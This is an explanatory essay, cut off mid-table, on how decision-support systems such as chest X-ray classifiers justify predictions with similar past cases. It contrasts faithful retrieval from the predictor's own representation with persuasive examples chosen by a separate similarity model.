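# Explaining a prediction with examples the model did not use: justification and persuasion in decision support

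## How similar cases are used to explain a prediction

An example explanation is one or more past cases that a decision-support system shows a person in support of a prediction. A program for reading chest X-rays might label a new image "pneumonia" and display a similar older X-ray with the same diagnosis, leaving the person to compare the two and decide. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, observe that ethical and legal concerns often keep a human as the final decision maker in high-stakes fields, and that a predicted label alone gives that person limited information. Past cases are a natural addition. Clinicians already reason by comparing the current patient with patients they remember, as Akash, Tadanki and Sivaswamy (2026) note in *CheXtriev*, a paper on finding similar chest X-rays.

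Using similar cases to support decisions predates today's image models. Kolodner (1991), in *Improving Human Decision Making through Case-Based Decision Aiding*, proposed having the computer retrieve past cases, which computers do well, and having the person use them as guidelines for the decision. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, instead used cases to support the output of a system whose workings its users could not inspect. A case used as a reminder only has to be relevant to the patient, but when a case is used as an explanation, people will also take it to show something about the machine.

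Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, reported that simply supplying the closest stored case had shortcomings, and argued for choosing cases by how useful they were as explanations. That advice is sensible, but the case that best convinces a reader may have little to do with how the machine produced its answer.

### From an X-ray to a label

The predictor is the model whose output the person has to weigh. Liu and colleagues built one for chest X-rays, which serves as the running example here. Their collection held 3,166 images, half labelled normal and half pneumonia. They trained the model on 60% of the images (about 1,900) and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

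A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. At 224 by 224 pixels, the size Akash and colleagues use, the grid has about 50,000 numbers. The predictor passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. In Liu and colleagues' system, most of the stack is ResNet-18, a standard image network, and the stack produces a list of 512 numbers near its end. This list is the representation, the form into which a model turns an input before making a prediction. The size is ordinary, and *CXR-LanIC* (2025), a more recent chest X-ray classifier, also has 512 numbers per image in its second-to-last layer. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything a radiologist would name, such as fluid at the base of the left lung.

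The last layer, called the classification head, turns the representation into a label. It computes one score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. With a score $s_P$ for pneumonia and $s_N$ for normal,

$$p(\text{pneumonia}) = \frac{e^{s_P}}{e^{s_P} + e^{s_N}}$$

Scores of 2.0 and −0.5, for instance, give a probability of about 0.92, and the system displays "pneumonia".

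During training, software adjusts the weights in every layer to raise the probability of the correct label on the training images. Because the head is simple, the earlier layers have to do most of the sorting. They place pneumonia images in one region and normal images in another, far enough apart for the head to separate them easily. Liu and colleagues' predictor classified 97.3% of its test X-rays correctly. Training does not reward the predictor for giving similar numbers to images that look similar to people.

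### From distances to a similar case

The 512 numbers can serve as coordinates, so that every image becomes a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe the usual arrangement: two sheep lie close together, and a sheep and a cake lie far apart. Liu and colleagues measure closeness by ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. For two images with representations $a$ and $b$,

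$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{512}(a_i - b_i)^2}$$

The nearest neighbour of a new case is the stored case with the smallest distance to it in a given representation. Another model would produce different coordinates for the same images, and quite possibly a different neighbour. The choice of distance formula often matters less. Akash and colleagues rank images by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. Because they first scale every list to the same length, Euclidean distance would rank the stored cases identically.

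When a new patient's X-ray arrives, the predictor computes its 512 numbers, and the head turns them into the prediction "pneumonia". The system then computes the distance from the new image to each of the roughly 950 training images labeled pneumonia, and shows the closest one beside the prediction.

Those 950 images shaped the head's weights during training, but the head computed its prediction for the new X-ray from only the 512 numbers and those weights. The search for a neighbour came afterwards. The neighbour is connected to the prediction because both depend on the same representation.

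There is some reason to think that distance between cases in a model's representation is related to its predictions. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) compared image classifiers with a much simpler rule, which averages the representations of each class and chooses the class whose average is nearest. As training went on, disagreement between the two tended to zero. Such a classifier therefore decides roughly by distance to each class's average in the last representation, and an individual neighbour is only a rough stand-in for that average.

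### Why the nearest case can look wrong

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a ResNet they trained to tell butterflies from moths, using pictures of two species of each. It separated the two classes almost perfectly. They then looked up one test picture's nearest neighbour in the classifier's 512-number representation. To a human eye, the neighbour did not look much like the test picture, and a different stored picture looked a good deal closer. The neighbour is a weak explanation because a person who sees it next to the prediction may well wonder what the two insects have in common.

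This is unsurprising given how the classifier was trained. The butterflies in the collection were peacocks and ringlets, which differ plainly in their markings, but the training labels were only "butterfly" and "moth". Training therefore did not penalize the classifier for a representation that puts a peacock right next to a ringlet.

In extreme cases, training removes almost all such differences. The 2020 study found that the representations of training images moved closer and closer to the average of their class, a pattern known as neural collapse. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the outcome as a single direction for each class, with all other information about the class suppressed. If the representations of 950 pneumonia images are nearly identical, tiny remaining differences determine which image is nearest. It is less clear how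 often ordinary predictors reach that state. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) cautions that collapse may not occur in standard training, so a builder should measure the spread within each class before assuming collapse has or hasn't occurred.

A classifier can also group images by a real feature that people would disregard. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and the drain shows up on later X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a test that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran on a classifier for collapsed lungs. It scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two X-rays may be neighbours for such a classifier mainly because both show a drain.

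People and models also judge similarity differently outside medicine. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that one common image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because they shared texture, colour or background. They also showed people and models sets of three images and asked for the odd one out. When one image came from a different category, classifiers matched human choices about as well as people's agreement with one another allows. When all three came from the same category, the same classifier matched the human choice 46% of the time, compared with a limit of about 66% set by human agreement and 33% for guessing. Example explanations depend on comparisons within a category, since the system has usually narrowed the search to a single class before it looks for a similar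 case.

Liu and colleagues measured the agreement for their own predictors. They showed people a reference image and two candidates and asked which candidate looked more like the reference. Distances in the classifier's representation matched people's answers 63.1% of the time for insects and 58.8% for X-rays, where chance is 50%. Much of the shortfall on X-rays may be noise in the human answers, because the judges were crowdworkers without medical training, and even a model of the same size trained only on such judgements agreed with them just 61.8% of the time. The corresponding model for insects reached 74.8%, so the mismatch there is harder to attribute to noise.

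### A second model to choose the cases

One remedy is to keep the predictor unchanged and use a separate model to pick the examples. This similarity model only judges which cases are alike. It can be trained on the human comparisons just described. Whenever people say that candidate A is more like the reference than candidate B, training moves A closer to the reference than B. In the butterfly illustration, a model of this kind found the picture that people would have picked.

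Using a separate retrieval model can appeal to an engineering team because the predictor keeps its accuracy and needs no retraining, and the examples on the screen start to look right. Good retrieval models also exist already. CheXtriev, which Akash and colleagues built to find similar X-rays, scored 55.1 on average precision (a measure of how high the relevant images rank in the results), while AnaXNet, a model designed for classification, scored 49.7 on the same test. Akash and colleagues conclude that features optimised for classification may not be the most effective for retrieval. They counted an image as relevant if it shared the finding in question, so the advantage goes beyond visual similarity.

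Liu and colleagues nevertheless warn that with this remedy, showing examples in support of a label "becomes persuasion rather than justification." The examples now come from a different representation than the one that produced the label, so they risk misleading or even deceiving the decision-maker.

Suppose a predictor for collapsed lung relies heavily on the presence of a chest drain. A patient whose lung has already re-expanded still has the drain in place, and the predictor wrongly outputs "collapsed lung". The predictor's own nearest neighbour for this X-ray might be an image of a very different chest with a drain. A radiologist would find that match strange, might notice the drain, and could begin to doubt the prediction. A similarity model would instead pick a collapsed-lung image that resembles the patient's in build, posture and the look of the lungs. That example is more convincing,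 but it removes the clue that the predictor relied on the drain.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In the collapsed-lung case, the predictor's own neighbour was more faithful but less plausible than the similarity model's choice.

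Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator attached to a finished model and trained on explanations written by humans. It produces fluent reasons that may have nothing to do with the model's decision. A similarity model trained on human comparisons is the same arrangement, except that it produces pictures instead of sentences. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since one that looked bad would at least put the judge on guard.

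They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. Explanations by example are also only partly faithful. Liu and colleagues describe a neighbour from the predictor's own representation as faithful, and it does reflect where the predictor placed the new image. But it doesn't show which parts of the image led to that placement, so the radiologist in the example still had to spot the drain unaided. A neighbour from a separate similarity model reflects even less of the predictor, since the prediction only determines which class the system searches. Liu and colleagues responded by training a single representation that both classifies well and matches human judgements of similarity.

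People cannot tell whether an example is faithful by looking at it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Users who rate an example as helpful or convincing are rating its plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) draws the same distinction between plausibility and faithfulness for language models. It adds that researchers have to assess faithfulness through indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly.

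## Deciding whether an example justifies or persuades

A radiologist who sees an older X-ray next to the label "pneumonia" will probably infer that the patient in that X-ray really had pneumonia, that the two X-rays are similar, and that the similarity had something to do with the prediction. The radiologist can look up that patient's diagnosis and compare the X-rays by eye, but can't confirm from the screen that the similarity is linked to the prediction, because that depends on the predictor's internal workings.

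Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a sample explanation in which a system calls a tumour malignant because, "to the model", it closely resembles certain other tumours. Without the words "to the model", the explanation would only describe how the tumours look to somebody. A system that shows an example in support of a prediction implies that the two cases are similar to the model, even if no caption says so. This implication is false when the system chose the example using a measure of similarity that the model doesn't use.

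An example justifies a prediction if the system chose it because it resembles the new case in the respects the predictor relied on. It persuades if it moves the person towards the prediction but the system chose it on other grounds. This distinction doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right, so a well-matched X-ray selected by an unrelated model is persuasion even when the patient does have pneumonia.

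The predictor never looked up the older X-ray, so "relied on" needs some care. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two standards for the explanations that language models write for their answers. Explanatory faithfulness is faithfulness in the usual sense. Causal faithfulness also requires the prediction to depend on the explanation, so the explanation has to come first. An X-ray that the system retrieves after the prediction can meet only the explanatory standard. It can support the statement "the predictor placed these two patients close together", but not "the predictor decided by comparing them".

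### What changes with a different representation

Liu and colleagues write the retrieval rule for justification as

$$\text{NN}\big(x,\; e(h),\; D_{\hat{y}}\big), \qquad \hat{y} = h(x)$$

Here $x$ is the new X-ray, $h$ is the predictor, $e(h)$ is its representation and $\hat{y}$ is its predicted label. NN returns the nearest neighbour of $x$ in $D_{\hat{y}}$, the set of training cases labelled $\hat{y}$. This restriction, the label filter, means the system can show only examples whose label matches the prediction.

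Now put a similarity model $g$ in place of $e(h)$:

$$\text{NN}\big(x,\; g,\; D_{\hat{y}}\big)$$

When $g$ replaces $e(h)$ in the rule, the predictor still supplies the label but no longer the distances. Two predictors for collapsed lung might respond to different features, one to the edge of the lung and the other to the chest drain, and both output "collapsed lung" for today's patient. With $e(h)$, they will often retrieve different old cases, because they place the X-rays at different distances from one another. With $g$, they retrieve the same case, so the retrieved X-ray can't help the radiologist find out which predictor is running.

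There is also a mathematical guarantee that disappears. The head computes each class score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, so the lead of pneumonia over normal is a weighted sum too. For an image with representation $a$, write the lead as $m(a) = w \cdot a + c$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $c$ is a constant. For two images with representations $a$ and $b$,

$$|m(a) - m(b)| = |w \cdot (a - b)| \le \lVert w \rVert \, d(a,b)$$

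The leads of two images differ by at most the distance between the images times the length of $w$. If a new X-ray scores 2.0 for pneumonia and −0.5 for normal, its lead is 2.5. If $w$ has length 1, the predictor must then label every image less than 2.5 away "pneumonia". Distance in $g$ gives no such guarantee, because two X-rays can be nearly identical in $g$ and still get opposite labels from the predictor.

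Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, offer a way to measure this. Among the cases an explanation applies to, sufficiency is the share that get the same prediction as the case it was meant to explain. An example can count as applying to every case within a fixed distance of it. Suppose that 50 of a month's X-rays lie within that distance of the displayed pneumonia image according to $g$, and that the predictor labels 30 of them pneumonia and 20 normal. Sufficiency is then 0.6, and a radiologist who concluded that the predictor labels such cases pneumonia would be wrong about 40% of them.

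Dasgupta and colleagues pair this with a measure of consistency, the extent to which cases with the same explanation also get the same prediction. Consistency is a poor test for a system with a label filter. Such a system can display a stored pneumonia image only for patients whom the predictor has labelled pneumonia. The filter therefore guarantees perfect consistency whatever similarity model the system uses, even if it picks a pneumonia image at random.

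### Choosing which cases to show

The representation determines which cases count as close. A builder also has to choose which close or distant cases to show, and Liu and colleagues describe several rules for this.

| Rule | Cases on the screen | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The nearest case with the predicted label | Shown |
| Neutral selection | The nearest case from every class | Hidden |
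| Persuasive selection | The nearest case from the predicted class and the furthest from the other class | Hidden in Liu and colleagues' experiments |

Under neutral selection, the radiologist would see the closest pneumonia image and the closest normal image to the patient's in the archive, and would decide without knowing the prediction. Liu and colleagues favour this rule to preserve people's agency. They acknowledge that it narrows attention to a small region of the data and may lead people to overlook the overall distribution. From one image of each class, the radiologist could not tell whether pneumonia is rare among patients like this one.

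The effect of persuasive selection is easiest to see when the predictor is wrong. Suppose it labels a healthy patient "pneumonia". The system then shows the pneumonia case most similar to the patient's and the normal case least similar to it. A radiologist who goes with the closer match will answer "pneumonia", because the normal case was chosen to look as different as possible. People were more accurate with this rule than with neutral selection, but Liu and colleagues used it only to test their representations and advise against it in practice. They also reject accuracy as the only goal, since a system could raise it by showing distant cases that steer people towards a particular answer.

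Persuasive selection can take both distances from the predictor's own representation. Each picture would then accurately reflect where the predictor placed that case, but the pair would still be slanted. Justification requires $e(h)$, but using it doesn't make every selection of cases fair.

The reverse combination, a similarity model with neutral selection, is less troubling than it may sound because the screen shows no predicted label to justify. The display works as a search tool. Lipton notes that a diagnosis model might help a doctor by pointing to similar cases, even if those cases don't explain how the model works.

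### Accidents, deception and second opinions

Many mismatches are probably unintentional. For example, a team might switch to a similarity model to get better-looking examples but leave the old caption in place, so the radiologist ends up with a false belief about the predictor. Lipton warns that people who optimise explanations to satisfy subjective demands may, "deliberately or not", produce explanations that are plausible but misleading.

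A mismatch becomes deception by design if, for example, the team knows that the predictor's own neighbours would expose its dependence on chest drains and replaces them for that reason. The same is true if the team tunes the similarity model to increase the number of predictions that users accept. The screen would look the same if the mismatch were innocent, so an auditor has to find out what the team knew and what it optimised. An accidental mismatch can also become deception if testers report that the new examples hide the drain problem and the team releases the system unchanged. Lipton points to a human parallel in college admissions, where officials have disguised racial or gender discrimination by attributing decisions to "leadership" or "originality".

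A third possibility is to tell users that a separate system found the examples. The examples then imply nothing about how the predictor reached its answer, and the radiologist can treat them as a second opinion. But the label filter is a problem here too, because a search limited to pneumonia cases can't find a case with a different diagnosis. To give a second opinion, the system has to search every class and show a normal X-ray when that is the closest match.

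### How much a lookalike should raise confidence

Some users don't care how the predictor works and only want to know whether its prediction is right. An example might help them judge this even if the predictor didn't use it. How much it should help depends on how often such examples turn up for right predictions compared with wrong ones.

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. Call a stored case a lookalike if it carries the predicted label and a person would find it convincingly similar to the patient. Let $r$ be the share of right predictions for which the system finds a lookalike, and $w$ the share of wrong ones (a plain number here, unrelated to the weights above). Bayes' rule gives

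$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{lookalike}) = \frac{0.9\,r}{0.9\,r + 0.1\,w}$$

Say that $r$ is 95% and $w$ is 80%. Among 1,000 patients, the system finds a lookalike for 855 of the 900 right predictions and 80 of the 100 wrong ones. A radiologist who sees a lookalike should therefore be 855/935, or 91.4%, confident that the prediction is right, barely more than the 90% that was reasonable before seeing it.

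Now let $w$ fall to 30% and leave everything else alone.

| Lookalikes among wrong predictions | Confidence if the system finds one | Confidence if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91.4% | 69% |
| 30% | 96.6% | 39% |

In the lower row, the absence of a lookalike is more informative than its presence. Lookalikes are absent for 45 right predictions and 70 wrong ones, so when the radiologist sees none, she should think the prediction more likely wrong than right. The examples may be equally convincing in both rows, but the rows differ in how often such examples accompany wrong predictions, and nobody can see that from a single patient.

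In *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. If a system likewise found lookalikes for 60% of its wrong predictions, and for 95% of its right ones, seeing a lookalike would raise confidence in a prediction from 90% to 93.4%.

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the examples are faithful. A similarity model could produce the 30% row and be quite useful. The predictor's own neighbours could be less useful, particularly if they often look wrong when the prediction is right, as in the butterfly illustration. To claim that examples help people spot errors, a builder has to estimate both rates from past predictions with known outcomes.

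### Why a large archive nearly always has a match

A label filter over a large archive tends to push a system towards the 80% row. The filter makes the example's label worthless as evidence, because the label matches the prediction whether the prediction is right or wrong. Without the filter, the closest match to an X-ray the model labelled pneumonia might be a normal X-ray, which would be a warning that the prediction could be wrong. With it, any remaining evidence has to come from how similar the two images look.

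Similarity becomes easier to find as the archive grows. Suppose that each stored pneumonia image has a small chance $q$ of resembling a patient whom the predictor has wrongly labelled pneumonia. If the images are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of $n$ images will do is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q$ at 0.12%, an archive of 300 pneumonia images contains a lookalike for 30% of these patients. At 950 images, about the number in Liu and colleagues' training set, the share is 68%, and at 1,350 it is 80%. Suppose also that the share for right predictions has already levelled off at 95%, because the other 5% are patients too unusual to match anybody. The hospital would then move from the lower row of the table to the upper one by collecting more X-rays. The predictor would be no worse, and the examples would look as good as before. These rates are invented, and the many near-duplicates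 in real archives would slow the rise, but adding images can't make a lookalike harder to find.

A similarity model that is good at finding convincing matches makes the problem worse, because it will find them for mistaken predictions too. A plain nearest-neighbour search also makes it worse, because it always returns the nearest pneumonia image, however dissimilar. Unless the builder sets a minimum similarity, the radiologist is never told that the search found no match, which would have lowered confidence to 39%. The minimum may need to rise as the archive grows.

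### The case for explanations built afterwards

Explaining an answer with material that played no part in producing it is a respectable tradition that comes from expert systems, programs that solve problems with rules and facts collected from human specialists. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, answered users' questions from a trace of the rules it had applied. But *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) describes it as an important early finding that paraphrasing a program's chain of reasoning does not make that reasoning easy to understand.

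Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that traces suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. They held that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the actual line of reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, compared this with how human experts explain their work. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from related knowledge such as textbooks. Wick suggested that if a program's method is too complicated for a particular user, the explanation could substitute a more understandable one. A similarity model does something close to this by offering a radiologist an understandable comparison, since no radiologist can follow 512 unnamed numbers.

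Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, asked whether an explanation deceives the user if it draws on knowledge the system did not use. Their program, RIETO, explained plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. When a user asked why a plan used a certain cutting insert, RIETO searched everything its builders had collected, including knowledge that the planning program had never applied. Kühn and Birk accepted the concern about deception for developers, who have to see what a system actually did to check that it works correctly, but they thought end users had different needs.

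They compare three plans: the one that would work best in practice, the one the planner proposes, and the one for which the explanation tool has the most convincing arguments. The machinist wants a plan close to the best one, and whether the tool and the planner agree matters much less. The tool's plan may even be better than the planner's, because the tool can apply all the relevant knowledge to one detail, while the planner probably had to ignore some of it to finish at all.

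This is a good argument, and part of it applies to medicine. A radiologist with a patient waiting has more reason to care about the patient's lungs than about how the predictor works. But RIETO could also report evidence against the planner. It looked first for rules that agreed with the plan, but if all the applicable rules pointed to a different value, it reported that it could not justify the planner's choice and listed those rules. Users could also propose a value of their own and see the arguments on both sides. A search restricted to the predicted label can't return contrary evidence, so Kühn and Birk's defence covers a similarity model only if it searches every class and reports disagreement.

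RIETO's explanations also gave machinists something they could check independently. One of its rules recommended a square insert of size 15 for cuts with a medium chip section, and the user could ask which textbook the rule came from. A single old X-ray offers no such general reason, because it shows only one patient, whom the system selected partly for having the right label.

Barzilay and colleagues had a different objection to reconstruction, which they considered redundant because the explainer has to repeat much of the program's reasoning in a separate process. They proposed that the expert system fill in a second representation, designed for communication, while it reasons. Their concern was how to divide the work between engineers, but their design also ties the explanation to what happened in that particular run.

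### When persuasion helps

One could also defend persuasion by its results. Suppose that a radiologist working alone correctly diagnoses 750 of 1,000 patients, and the predictor correctly diagnoses 900. Examples that convinced the radiologist to accept every prediction would reduce wrong diagnoses from 250 to 100. Given that benefit, it may seem minor that the examples came from a representation the predictor did not use.

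Jacovi and Goldberg concede that unfaithful explanations can help. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights never reflect how the model decided, but users do better with them because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers. They conclude that better performance shows only that plausibility correlates with correctness. The 30% row of the earlier table is a similar case. Such a system deserves credit for helping people, but not for explaining why the model gave its answer.

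Persuading people to accept every prediction does harm when the predictor is wrong. Suppose the radiologist, left alone, would have caught 50 of the predictor's 100 errors. If the examples always persuade, the radiologist catches none of them. Examples that persuaded only when the predictor was right could bring the number of correct decisions to 950. If the radiologist accepts everything, the hospital might as well use the predictor alone, but a hospital that keeps a radiologist in charge presumably wants those 50 errors caught.

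Some of the harm can also come later. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, point out that an explanation that hides a model's true decision process can lead users to incorrect inferences and then to bad decisions. After a month of seeing examples with well-matched lungs, a radiologist may reasonably conclude that the collapsed-lung predictor examines lungs. That belief might do little harm in an emergency department, where few patients have drains yet, but it could do a great deal on a surgical ward, where many do. Accuracy figures from the emergency department would not reveal this risk.

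Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, is more moderate. Herman calls an explanation strategy descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that match to suit the user. This sense of "persuasive" is broader than the one in Liu and colleagues' warning. It includes cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that a person can read it, which few people would call dishonest. Herman leaves open when adapting an explanation becomes unethical.

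Herman mainly worries about how researchers score explanations. People trust and understand a model better when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation can score higher on people's reactions by agreeing with the mistake, even as the explanation becomes less faithful. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) repeats the warning and adds that human evaluations are strongly biased towards simpler descriptions. A similarity model trained on crowdworkers' judgements is exposed to this problem from the start, because its training objective is agreement with people.

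Herman suggests producing the most faithful explanation first and adapting it to the user in a separate step. When the explanation is an example, a system could retrieve the 20 nearest pneumonia cases in $e(h)$ and then use $g$ to choose the one that a person would find easiest to compare with the patient. The chosen case would still be fairly close to the patient in the predictor's representation. The builder could also report how its distance compares with that of the nearest case, for example 1.3 against 1.0. If none of the 20 looks like the patient, the system should still show one of them, because widening the search until it found a case that looked more similar would hide a mismatch that the radiologist needs to see.

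## Retrieving examples from the predictor itself

Searching for the nearest cases in $e(h)$ is the simplest way to tie examples to a prediction, but there are several others, and they can select different old X-rays. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compares them as relevance measures, which are formulas that score each training case against the new case. The system shows the case with the best score. The measures differ in how much computation they need and in what a caption could truthfully claim about the example. A builder can also change the predictor so that it computes its label by comparing the new case with stored ones.

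### Distance in the last hidden layer

The running example already uses this measure, which takes little computation. The builder runs every training image through the predictor once and saves the 512 numbers from the last hidden layer as a list. For 1,900 images, the lists take up about 4 megabytes and a search takes a fraction of a second. The builder has to recompute the lists whenever the predictor changes. Otherwise, the search will compare numbers from two different representations, and the examples it returns will not reflect either version of the predictor.

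Although the head uses nothing but these 512 numbers, a shared representation is not enough. Imagine a predictor whose representation has two numbers instead of 512, and whose head uses only the second. Say that the lead of pneumonia over normal is twice the second number, so the weights are $w = (0, 2)$. The new X-ray is $x = (5, 0.2)$, and two stored cases with the predicted label are $a = (5.1, 0.9)$ and $b = (8, 0.2)$. Then

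$$d(x,a) = \sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.7^2} \approx 0.71, \qquad d(x,b) = \sqrt{3^2 + 0^2} = 3.0$$

Plain distance picks $a$, although the head gives $x$ and $b$ the same lead of 0.4, or a 60% probability of pneumonia. The lead of $a$ is 1.8, or 86%. The radiologist therefore sees a fairly clear case of pneumonia next to a borderline one. The first number, which had no effect on the prediction, made $a$ the closer match.

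This is consistent with the earlier guarantee that nearby cases have similar leads. The leads of $x$ and $a$ differ by 1.4, and the guarantee allows a difference of at most $2 \times 0.71$, or about 1.41. But the converse doesn't hold, since cases with exactly the same lead can be far apart.

The problem arises even when no weight is exactly zero, as is usual in real heads. With two classes, the lead is a single weighted sum of the 512 numbers, so an image's representation can change in 511 independent directions without changing the lead. Euclidean distance counts all 512 directions equally. Neural collapse would shrink most of the irrelevant differences, but where it hasn't happened, they may account for much of the distance between two X-rays. A small distance therefore supports a caption stating that the predictor represented the two patients similarly, but not one stating that this similarity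 mattered for the label.

### Weighting each number by its contribution

An obvious fix is to weight each number in the search by its importance in the prediction. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) does this with a "twin system", which pairs a neural network with a nearest-neighbour search over the same dataset. The search runs as a separate module, but unlike a similarity model such as $g$, it takes all of its numbers from the predictor.

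When the representation feeds straight into the head, the contribution of the $i$-th number is that number multiplied by its weight. The system compares contributions instead of the raw numbers:

$$d_c(x,a) = \sqrt{\sum_i (w_i x_i - w_i a_i)^2}$$

In the two-number example, the contributions are (0, 0.4) for $x$, (0, 1.8) for $a$ and (0, 0.4) for $b$. The distance to $a$ is 1.4 and the distance to $b$ is 0, so the system now shows $b$.

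Looking up a stored case with the same lead would lose too much, because different evidence can produce the same lead. If both weights were 1, the cases (1, 3) and (3, 1) would each have a lead of 4, but their contributions would be 2.8 apart. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, describe the effect of matching on contributions as finding neighbours that the network puts in the same class and for which similar features were important.

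When the head has a separate score for each class, Kenny and Keane use the weights into the predicted class. However, a number fed into the head could add the same large amount to both the pneumonia score and the normal score. Softmax would cancel it out, but it would still count as a large contribution to pneumonia. With two classes, a builder can avoid this by using the pneumonia weights minus the normal weights.

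Some networks have further layers between the representation and the output, so there is no single weight to multiply by. For these, Kenny and Keane estimate contributions with DeepLIFT, which traces an output score back through the layers and divides it among the earlier numbers. On a laptop, this took a little under two hours for 60,000 small images with 1,000 numbers each. After that, weighting a new case took less than 30 seconds, and finding its neighbours took less than 0.05 seconds. The neighbours' label matched the network's for 99.6% of test images on average, compared with 85% for unweighted neighbours from the same layer. However, Kenny and Keane had first removed the training cases that the network got wrong.

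A team that has bought its predictor from a vendor may not be able to see the predictor's weights. Nugent and Cunningham's 2005 system works without them. It makes random variations of the new case, records the predictor's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients of that model then weight the search for examples. This requires many runs of the predictor, and the examples can only be as faithful as the linear approximation. It also becomes very slow if the builder wants separate weights for every stored case. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, estimated that LIME, a later generalisation of the same idea, would need over a year to process all of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

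*NObSP* (2026), a recent method related to the twin system, ranks training cases by the cosine similarity of their contributions to the predicted class. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the contributions. In the two-number example, $a$ and $b$ would tie with a perfect score, because all of the evidence in both cases comes from the second number. That score supports the claim that the predictor used the same mix of evidence for both patients, but not that the evidence was equally strong. For a borderline patient, the plain distance between contributions seems better.

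The contributions are still those of unnamed numbers, so the radiologist sees two whole X-rays and has to guess what they share. Kenny and colleagues address this by matching parts of images. Their method finds the region of the new image that mattered most to the prediction, then searches the 50 nearest training images for the most similar region, considering only regions that were also important to the neighbour's classification. In one of their examples, a classifier had labelled a zebra "fence", and the matched regions showed blue background and grass from training photographs of fences. For the collapsed-lung predictor, the same method might outline the chest drain in both X-rays.

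Kenny and colleagues describe the matched region as the place where the network learned the feature, but the search shows only that the regions are similar. They did find that such regions matter collectively. When they hid regions that counted towards the class in a set of bird photographs and trained the network further, accuracy fell to 46%, compared with 62% when they hid random regions. But to find out whether a particular training image affected a particular prediction, a builder has to examine the training.

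### Comparing gradients

Training reduces the loss, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. For each case, the gradient lists how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Hanawa and colleagues recommend comparing cases by the cosine similarity of their gradients, mainly because this measure did best in their tests. In their notation, $z$ is an image together with its label, and $\ell$ is the loss:

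$$R(z,z') = \cos\big(\nabla \ell(z),\, \nabla \ell(z')\big)$$

The system uses the predicted label for the new case because nobody knows the true one yet. Two cases get a high score if training on either would push the weights in the same direction.

Hanawa and colleagues work out what this means for a linear layer such as the head. Let $r$ be the list of class probabilities minus the correct answer, where the correct answer is 1 for the case's label and 0 for every other class. The gradient for the weights of class $k$ is the representation multiplied by $r_k$, which gives

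$$R = \cos(r_x, r_a)\,\cos(x, a)$$

With only two classes, the first factor is always 1 or −1. If the predictor gives the new X-ray a 60% probability of pneumonia and labels it pneumonia, $r_x$ is (−0.4, 0.4). The factor is 1 for every training image labelled pneumonia, because its $r$ points the same way, such as (−0.1, 0.1), and −1 for every image labelled normal, because its $r$ points the opposite way. The second factor can't be negative, because ResNet-18 produces no negative numbers in its last representation, so no normal image can outrank a pneumonia image.

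With a two-class head, gradient similarity in effect filters examples by label, so removing a separate label filter won't show a builder any more contrary cases. Among images with the predicted label, gradient similarity gives the same ranking as cosine similarity between representations.

It also has the weakness that contributions were meant to fix. The table compares the new X-ray, (5, 0.2), with $a$, $b$ and one more stored case, all of which have the predicted label.

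| Measure | $a$ = (5.1, 0.9) | $b$ = (8, 0.2) | (1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between representations (lower is closer) | 0.71 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Distance between contributions (lower is closer) | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
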